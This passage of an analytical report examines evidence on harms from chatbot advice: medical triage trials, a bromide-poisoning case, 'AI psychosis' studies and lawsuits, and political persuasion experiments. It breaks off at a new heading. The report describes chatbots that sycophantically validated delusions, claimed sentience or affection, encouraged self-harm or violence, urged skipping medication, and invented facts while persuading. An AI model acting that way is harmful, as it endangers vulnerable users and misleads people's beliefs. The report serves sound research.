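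The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a study in which researchers worked with doctors to draw up ten medical scenarios. More than 1,200 British participants, most without medical training, received a scenario detailing symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. They had to chat with a model, such as ChatGPT or Meta's Llama, and work out what to do next, for example whether to call an ambulance or treat the problem at home. A panel of doctors had already decided the right course of action.

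*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that the models' diagnostic accuracy was 94.5 per cent when they received the cases directly, but 34.5 per cent when laypeople worked with them. Participants chose the right course of action less than half the time. Their decisions were no better than those of people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026).

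Breda and colleagues attribute the drop largely to participants without medical training leaving out or misdescribing important details in what they typed. Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bad headache but doesn't mention that it reached full force within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. Advice to rest and take a painkiller would fit the message but could be disastrous for the patient. A doctor would ask how the headache started. The patient can't spot the problem by reading the answer carefully, because the answer doesn't mention the sudden onset and the patient doesn't know that it matters.

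The models alone were 94.5% accurate, so a user who caught and corrected every mistake could have raised accuracy by at most 5.5 percentage points. Involving the participants lowered it by 60 points. A drop that large shows that "filter" is a poor description of the user's role. The user may accept a wrong answer, but may also prevent the model from reaching a right one.

The harm formula can account for this only if e, the flaw rate, is measured in real conversations. Someone who tested these models on complete case descriptions would estimate that about 5 per cent of diagnoses were wrong, but far more conversations with ordinary people ended in a wrong diagnosis. A developer who relies on examination-style tests will therefore underestimate the risk, perhaps by a factor of ten.

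The participants were acting out a scenario, which could bias the result in either direction. A person who is ill can feel the symptoms and has a strong reason to describe them properly. But the participants had all the important facts written in front of them, whereas a real patient may be frightened, in pain or unaware that two symptoms are connected.

### Newer models and better questions

The models in the Oxford trial are now old, and there is some encouraging evidence about newer ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected that the test forced the model to pick one of four letters and stopped it from asking questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2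 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 scenarios in both an exam format and the style of a patient's message, and blamed the failures on the format. But the researchers wrote the patients' messages themselves, so the study shows what newer models can do with a reasonable message, but not whether worried people will write one or act correctly on the reply.

Having the chatbot ask the questions seems to help a good deal. Breda and colleagues at Google invited Fitbit app users to discuss their real symptoms with a chatbot built on Gemini. They randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of it. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, while the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of those four used the standard questions that doctors learn in training, and the other two chose their own.

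The researchers then checked whether the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one a participant had received from a clinician. The interviewing versions were on average about 28 per cent more accurate than the user-led one. Accuracy did not differ reliably between questions that came from medical training and questions that came from the model, so the improvement apparently came from drawing the information out.

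In 517 cases, the chatbot's lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. The clinicians could not ask questions of their own, so this doesn't quite show that the chatbot is better than doctors. The comparison did not cover what people did afterwards, so the more accurate lists may not have led to better decisions.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a structured chatbot with a plain one for people preparing to see a doctor. People who used the structured chatbot more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated its conversations as more comprehensive, though both kinds were similarly safe. The chatbot helps patients give their doctor better information, and the doctor still makes the medical judgement.

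Financial advice from chatbots has the same weakness. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, economists at Stanford and MIT found that language models generally give good long-term guidance but that its quality varies substantially with how users write their prompts. Bobbi Rebell, a financial planner whom Morga interviewed, similarly complained that AI is "not asking you all the questions."

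### How bad the results can be

Most people who act on advice that turns out badly probably lose some money or time. In an online Harris Poll for NerdWallet, a personal finance company, 29 per cent of Americans who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice said it had hurt their finances, while 39 per cent said it had helped. People can misjudge this, since a sound investment can lose money and a reckless one can make money, but the answers suggest that acting on the advice has real effects, both good and bad.

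*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a medical case report, describes a much worse outcome. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold.

He turned out to have bromism, a form of poisoning common in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay and was still well two weeks after leaving.

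The man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

The doctors never saw the patient's conversation with ChatGPT, so they don't know exactly what it told him. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, but the doctors thought the answer had probably concerned another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply also included bromide. The reply contained a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

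OpenAI did not dispute the details when Live Science asked about the case for its article *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*. A spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition.

We can't infer from one case how often such things happen, and this man had a dangerous plan before he consulted the chatbot. But the case does show what can happen when a person acts on an answer that might have been accurate in another context. If the doctors' guess is right, this was the same problem as in the Oxford example, because his question left out the one fact that would have changed the answer. The case also shows that a delay can give little protection, since he didn't reconsider while he ordered the bromide, waited for it and ate it for three months.

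### What people would otherwise have relied on

A natural objection is that people have always acted on doubtful advice from search engines, relatives, magazines and self-help books. If someone would otherwise have followed a worse tip from a cousin, the chatbot has done some good even if its answer was imperfect. On this view, only the harm beyond what the replaced advice would have caused should count against chat.

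This seems the right way to judge whether people should use chatbots, and most people's other sources are far from ideal. In the Gallup survey that Morga reported, 73 per cent of Americans who had sought financial advice relied on their own internet research and 35 per cent on a relative, while only about a third went to a professional adviser. It is harder to find out how chatbots compare with these sources, because most of the trials compare one kind of chatbot conversation with another.

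| Trial | What people used | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Chatbot advice on a personal problem | Chatbot conversation about hobbies | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Oxford trial | Chatbot help with a medical scenario | Other methods, such as internet search | Decisions no better |
| Breda and colleagues | Chatbot that interviews the user | Chatbot that the user leads | Interviewing more accurate |
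| Visit-preparation study | Structured chatbot | Plain chatbot | Patients felt better prepared |

Only the Oxford trial tests the objection directly, and its result partly supports both sides. People with a chatbot did no better than people using other methods, even with a model that could diagnose almost every case on its own. But the reports of the trial don't show that they did worse, so for this task and those models, chat seems to have been about as risky as what people were already doing. Luettgau and colleagues' trial doesn't show whether AI advice on a personal problem is better or worse than a friend's, because nobody in it talked to a friend.

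The right comparison for a chatbot's advice also depends on what the person would otherwise have done. Among those who had used AI for physical health advice, 58 per cent told KFF that they later followed up with a doctor, so for them the chatbot was often an extra source. About one in five people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and for many of them the alternative may have been a web search or nothing. A mediocre answer could be an improvement on that, but these people also have nobody to correct a bad one. The comparison is least favourable when someone would have seen a doctor but decides not to because of the chatbot's answer. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whom its users would otherwise have asked.

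Internet search is also becoming a less independent baseline for judging chatbots. Sixty per cent of American adults told Pew Research Center that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A future trial comparing chatbots with search would partly compare one AI answer with another, so a chatbot could look harmless only because search had the same faults.

Matching the alternatives doesn't justify the lower standard for chat. While a person choosing where to get advice should compare the chatbot with a search engine or a friend, a developer deciding how much effort to spend on it should compare it with the better chatbot that effort would produce. Breda and colleagues improved accuracy substantially by having the model ask questions first, so for medical advice at least, a chatbot can be no worse than a web search and still fall well short of what its developer could provide.

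## Harm to vulnerable users in long conversations

The trials of chatbot advice mostly studied ordinary problems and short exchanges, but some people talk to a chatbot for hours a day over weeks or months, and some of them are ill, grieving, very young or badly short of sleep. A tenant who misses an error about the law would see the mistake if somebody pointed it out, but a person with a delusion, which psychiatrists define as a fixed belief that does not give way to conflicting evidence, may dismiss the correction.

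Journalists use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which people's delusions began or got worse during heavy chatbot use, whatever the cause. It is not a recognised diagnosis. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality that can involve delusions, hallucinations or disordered thought. Delusions are the main symptom in the AI-related cases, and reports mention the other two much less often.

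### How a conversation could feed a delusion

Several groups of researchers have proposed much the same explanation, which Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, call a "delusional feedback loop". Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, start their version with everyday use, such as help with work or study, which leads the person to trust the chatbot and enjoy talking to it. The loop then runs roughly like this:

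1. The person mentions a tentative belief, perhaps that a coincidence was a message or that an amateur theory might be important. Loneliness, stress and lack of sleep make this more likely, and people confide more readily when they don't expect to be judged.
2. The chatbot validates the belief. Sycophancy makes agreement more likely than a challenge.
3. The chatbot elaborates on the belief with reasons, names and plans, some of them invented. The person now has a detailed theory instead of a hunch.
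4. The person withdraws from friends and relatives who disagree, because they seem slow or hostile beside a chatbot that always understands.
5. The belief grows stronger, and the person returns with a bolder version for the chatbot to validate.

In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) draw on older psychosis research, which holds that isolation helps keep delusions going by cutting people off from the more ordinary explanations other people could offer for what is happening to them.

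Agreement alone could make a user far too confident in an idea. Suppose a man thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he has made a great discovery in physics. He treats each encouraging reply from a chatbot as weak evidence, one and a half times as likely if the idea is good as if it is bad. By the ordinary rules of probability, ten such replies would raise his estimate to about 75 per cent. But if the chatbot would have encouraged him either way, its replies are not evidence about the idea, and he should still be at 5 per cent. His only mistake is assuming that the praise depends on the quality of the idea. If a friend had expressed a doubt of equal weight after each reply, his estimate would have ended at 5 per cent.

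One objection to this account is that chatbots may simply be the latest technology to feature in people's delusions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary by Carlbring and Andersson, points out that patients in earlier decades believed that radio or television was sending them messages. But it acknowledges that a chatbot, unlike a television, responds to the user, and that a fluent system that responds can seem authoritative or personal.

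The other objection is that the illness may come first. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that already vulnerable people are drawn into heavy chatbot use, which then worsens their condition. In that case the loop would still do harm, but it would not explain why the person became ill.

### What people and chatbots wrote to each other

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed the conversations of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbot use. Many came through a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, about four-fifths of them with GPT-4o.

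The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, read the logs and drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A language model then applied the codes to all the messages. In a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority view of human raters 78 per cent of the time. Agreement varied a good deal between codes and was barely better than chance for one of them, so the percentages are approximate. Two researchers also checked every message the model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent.

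| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help, after suicidal thoughts | 56.4% of cases |
| Chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm, after suicidal thoughts | 9.9% of cases |
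| Chatbot discouraged violence, after violent thoughts | 16.7% of cases |
| Chatbot encouraged violence, after violent thoughts | 33.3% of cases |

(The paper also gives 17 per cent for the last figure in one place. This may be a slip, since it is almost the same as the figure for discouraging violence.)

The second and third steps of the loop are easy to find in these logs. The chatbots often rephrased what a user had written, called it original and claimed it had grand implications. When one user mentioned an earlier discussion of whether AI could feel stillness, the chatbot called the subject "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Another user started using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

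Affection was common too. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times more likely to express it within the next three messages, and about four times more likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become romantic.

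The study has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so the figures don't measure how often long conversations go wrong. Chatbots may flatter contented users just as much. The logs are better evidence about whether having a human read the replies prevents harm. These users read the replies, often thousands of them, and were still harmed. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

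### Whether newer models do better

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used the same logs to test newer models. They selected 677 conversation histories from 18 of the users, of which 589 were distinct because some tested more than one behaviour. Most were close to the maximum of 20 messages. The researchers showed each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply. They then replaced that reply with the original chatbot's and repeated the process at the user's next message. Another language model scored every reply for 16 behaviours, which the researchers grouped into categories.

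| Replies | Delusional content | Claims of affection or sim­ilar bonds | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning version | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | under 1% |

Every model scored better than the original replies in these categories and on sycophancy. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked histories that contained harmful replies. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, yet it also did much better when they ran it again. About half of the apparent fall in delusional content between the original replies and GPT-5.4 therefore appears without any change of model. The original chatbots may also have had saved memories or hidden instructions that the test left out. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the second run of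 GPT-4o is fairer, and still shows a large fall in delusional content, from 50.3 to 15.6 per cent.

Progress was less consistent on other measures. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2 per cent of the cases where a reply should have done so, compared with 25 per cent for the original chatbots and 5 per cent for a small Qwen model. Larger and newer models were not always better than others in the same family. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, expressed bonds with the user about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0 per cent against 13.6).

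Longer conversations made several of the problems worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. A developer who tests only short exchanges would miss this increase, and the people in these cases were having very long conversations.

OpenAI's own tests also show improvement. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to GPT-5 that more than 170 clinicians helped prepare. OpenAI compared the October version with the August one on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations for each subject, and measured how many replies met its standard.

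| Subject | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% |

OpenAI chose hard cases for its tests, so the results don't show how often its models fail in ordinary use. It also wrote the standard and ran the tests itself. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a score of 92 per cent is less exact than it looks. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies from the new model than from GPT-4o.

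OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 per cent reliable in long conversations that it had chosen for their difficulty. Later results from DelusionEval are less reassuring, though the two tests used different conversations and standards. DelusionEval is also limited because a model's replies don't affect the messages that follow. A better model might have steered the user away from delusion long before the twentieth message, and a worse one might have made the delusion stronger. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how later models behave.

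### What doctors have seen

Case reports, unlike chat logs, include an examination of the patient. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. After taking psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at a recreational event, he slept about five hours in six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o. He came to believe his brain had been rewired and perfected.

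He later gave the doctors a transcript. The chatbot had offered some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it also told him, "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he tried to check whether he was ill by asking what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight and treated his willingness to ask as a strength, which gave him a reason to think he was well.

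In the emergency department he refused an antipsychotic drug, citing the chatbot's advice, and the doctors detained him in hospital. Their care plan included "no ChatGPT". He improved over several weeks and later wrote that he had started to ignore all advice from family, friends and doctors, which is broadly consistent with the fourth step of the loop.

Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The man's recovery doesn't show the cause, because he stopped taking drugs, began to sleep, received treatment and gave up ChatGPT at around the same time. The chatbot's role in his refusal of medicine is clearer, since he gave its advice as a reason.

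*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports a similar problem in a 19-year-old man already diagnosed with psychosis. He spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which he described as "the only person that understands me". It agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip doses of his medicine, though lack of insight into his illness may also have led him to miss doses. His delusions weakened over about three months after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections and agreed limits on his chatbot use.

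*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports the case of a 13-year-old girl who had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot over three months. The chatbot falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a family history of mood disorder, had been bullied, probably had a viral illness and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Doctors later diagnosed her with bipolar disorder.

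In all three cases, someone other than the user noticed that something was wrong. A partner and a friend took the man to hospital, the 19-year-old's parents reported his growing secrecy, and the girl's parents found the messages after confiscating her phone. The human-reader premise is that the user will notice such problems, but an adult who lives alone may have nobody else to notice them if they don't.

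Doctors tend to publish striking cases, so researchers have also searched medical records. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that a team led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard looked for mentions of chatbots in the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences. The most common problem was worsened delusions, in 11 patients, and other cases involved suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients whose chatbot use seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or relieve loneliness. The university says the study does not document a direct causal link, but Østergaard believes the known cases are only "the tip of the iceberg".

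In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) describe a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients, they found 28 with a psychotic disorder whose notes described chatbot use that made the psychosis worse. They judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients and had set off new symptoms in only three, who had previously been healthy.

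Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with three of the 17 psychotic patients whose chatbot use appeared harmless. People may be most susceptible early in the illness, when a belief is still taking shape and nobody has yet recognised it as a symptom. Another possible explanation is that doctors ask new patients more questions about their recent activities. Twenty-four of the 28 interactions entered the records after the release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, but chatbots were also becoming more popular. Bergson and colleagues say that their study design cannot establish causation.

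Both searches probably missed many cases, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots. The Danish rate was about 0.07 per cent of patients and the Vanderbilt rate 0.013 per cent, but the Danish figure included many kinds of harm. For delusions alone, it was 0.02 per cent.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI can search for signs of trouble among all its users, including people who never see a doctor. Its October 2025 estimates are small percentages of a very large number of users. Shah and Morrin convert the first estimate to 560,000 people, which implies about 800 million weekly users. The other two counts below use the same total.

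| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

We can't add these figures together, because some users show more than one sign. OpenAI also warns that when the signs are so rare, small differences in method can greatly change the results. Suppose 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis in a given week, and a detector finds 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the apparent rate would be nearly three times the true one. The count could also be too low, since someone in distress may never mention it or may use euphemisms.

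The estimates show that very many conversations involve a user whose judgement may be impaired, but they don't show what effect ChatGPT has on people. The World Health Organization puts schizophrenia alone at roughly one person in 300, so several hundred thousand users could show signs of psychosis in a week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. A safeguard that depends on the user's good judgement is missing when that judgement is impaired, whatever the cause.

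Bergson and colleagues think that their figure of 0.013 per cent agrees with OpenAI's figures, including its estimate that 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The similarity means little, because the first number is a share of patients over more than three years and the second is a share of messages.

### Loneliness and dependence

Most of this evidence concerns severe illness, but long conversations might also do milder harm to many more people. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbot safety, lists compulsive use, broken sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the harms that can develop even when no single reply looks unsafe.

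Researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked for such effects in a 2025 four-week randomised trial of nearly a thousand people. They assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or one of two kinds of voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and they socialised less with other people.

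The researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot, however, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The randomised comparisons gave smaller and mixed results. Personal conversations, for instance, were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

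### When someone else is hurt

Olisaeloka and colleagues mention a man who allegedly killed his mother and himself after a paranoid spiral linked to conversations with a chatbot. Abesadze and colleagues' review appears to include the same case, describing a 56-year-old man with a history of harmful drinking and a previous suicide attempt. The chatbot reportedly reinforced his belief that he was being watched.

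We don't know whether he would have become violent anyway. But his mother had no chance to notice or reject the chatbot's errors, because the only person reading its replies was her son, whose judgement had failed.

In the chat logs, one user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he wanted to kill people who worked there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, and told him that if he still wanted to "burn them" afterwards, he should do it with her beside him.

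### The lawsuits

Some of these harms are now the subject of lawsuits, mostly against OpenAI. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family. In its response, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used the product, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use.

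These positions are partly compatible. A chatbot could recommend a crisis line many times and still make things worse in other messages, so counting its good replies doesn't measure the effect of its bad ones. The chatbots in the logs sometimes discouraged self-harm and sometimes encouraged it.

Two legal organisations filed seven more suits against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included addiction, delusions and suicide. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued the company and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to take her own life (*Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, The Straits Times, 2026). The following month, *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death* (So, 2026) reported a complaint said to be the first about the company's impact on disabled people.

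On 16 October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15 and, according to the complaint, had no history of mental illness. His family alleges that over three months ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering. The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT caused their psychosis, from which they are now recovering. Tech Justice Law expects all three suits to join a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

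Another lawsuit is more about bad medical advice. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medicine and that she died as a result, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because complaints present one side's version of events and lawyers choose cases they think they can win. They may still produce useful evidence, since courts can make companies hand over complete conversations and internal documents that outside researchers seldom see.

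### Why deaths among users do not show causation

With enough users, some will die by suicide whether or not the product affects them. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, the number of deaths would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year, or about 1,400 a week

We should expect these deaths even if ChatGPT had no effect at all. Since these are weekly users, most of those 1,400 people would have used ChatGPT within a few days of their deaths. Many would probably have discussed their suicidal thoughts with it too, given that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of planning or intent. If someone who died had recently talked to ChatGPT about suicide, that is tragic, but it is therefore not evidence on its own that the chatbot contributed to the death.

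The true number could be well above or below 72,000, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. The argument holds as long as the number is far larger than the handful of deaths that have reached the courts or the news.

By the same calculation, ChatGPT would cause about 720 deaths a year if it raised the suicide rate among its users by 1 per cent, and prevent about 720 if it lowered the rate by the same amount. Either change would be too small to distinguish from normal variation in national statistics, so OpenAI can't take reassurance from the calculation. A chatbot reply that encourages a suicidal person is a serious failure whatever the base rate, even if nobody can prove that it changed the outcome.

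*The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, similarly concludes that existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause psychosis or make it worse. Several kinds of study could provide better evidence.

Researchers could compare a person's chatbot use in the days before a crisis with the same person's use in earlier, ordinary weeks. Family history and other lasting traits could not explain a difference, because they would be the same in both periods. But an illness in its early stages can itself lead to sleepless nights and more time with a chatbot, which weakens the comparison.

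Doctors can also watch what happens when a patient stops using a chatbot and starts again. Abesadze and colleagues describe a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she was communicating with a dead relative. Her symptoms returned when she continued to use AI, but she had also stopped taking her medication by then, so the relapse has at least two possible explanations.

The most convincing test would be randomised. Companies often release changes to some users before others. If OpenAI first gave a new safeguard to a random half of a large group, researchers could compare hospital admissions and deaths between the two halves, and no user would lose anything they already had.

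By a standard rule for planning trials, such a trial would have to follow roughly 30 million users for a year to detect a 10 per cent difference in suicides. No university could recruit that many people, but it is less than 4 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users in late 2025. Linking chat accounts to medical and death records without violating people's privacy would be harder. In their study of the chat logs, Moore and colleagues propose a more modest start: companies would share anonymised reports of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities.

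## How chatbots change what people believe

Even a short conversation with a chatbot can change what a healthy person believes. In experiments with ordinary adults, about ten minutes is often enough. This is a particular problem for the human-reader premise. Someone who reads dangerous advice about a medicine can still reconsider before taking the medicine, but they have no such chance when the harm is a false belief, because reading the answer causes the harm.

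The belief then affects how the person reads later answers. If a chatbot has convinced someone that a vaccine is dangerous, that person is less likely to notice later errors that support that belief (a lower d) and more likely to act on them (a higher a). Other people may be harmed too, since the beliefs of voters and parents affect people who never saw the conversation.

### Rational persuasion and manipulation

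Changing people's minds can do them good, so *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a 2024 paper led by researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, while manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. Because the difference is in the method, a chatbot could manipulate someone into a true belief, for example by inventing a frightening story to discourage smoking.

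The premise fits rational persuasion well, because a reader who follows a good argument is using the judgement the premise relies on. Manipulation bypasses that judgement. To resist it, the reader would have to recognise it during the conversation, which is hard when an invented statistic looks just like a real one.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with almost 77,000 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The models had instructions to argue for a particular side. Participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards that side than people who had no persuasive conversation.

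Talking to GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 52 per cent. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then compared several things that might make a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 points |
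| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| Picking the reply predicted to persuade best (open models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

The third row reports results from a version of the technique that developers use to train ordinary chat models, with persuasion as the target instead of approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would shift the user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build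 a persuasive chatbot without relying on a large company or being bound by its safeguards.

Personal information made models very little more persuasive, though many people worry most about messages tailored to the individual. Facts and evidence worked better than storytelling or appeals to the user's moral values. Across the various instructions, models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims.

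Those claims were often less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate fell from 78 per cent to 62 per cent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would shift people by 15.9 points on average, and those who disagreed at the start by 26.5 points. They also estimated that nearly 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

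The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*).

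### Voters in three countries

Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the American experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and adapt its arguments to the participant's stated preferences.

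The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional adverts in the previous two elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters towards Trump by 1.5 points, according to Waldron, or 2.3, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. American voters may have been harder to move because they already knew a lot about both candidates.

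Facts mattered here too. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from citing them, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 per cent in Poland. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than chatbots supporting their opponents, even though the chatbots had been told to stick to facts.

Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. This makes the result more troubling for the human-reader premise, because their opinions moved despite a warning that most chatbot users don't get. But a changed opinion doesn't prove that a reader failed to judge freely, since some participants may have learned something true about a candidate's policies.

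### Newer models against expert persuaders

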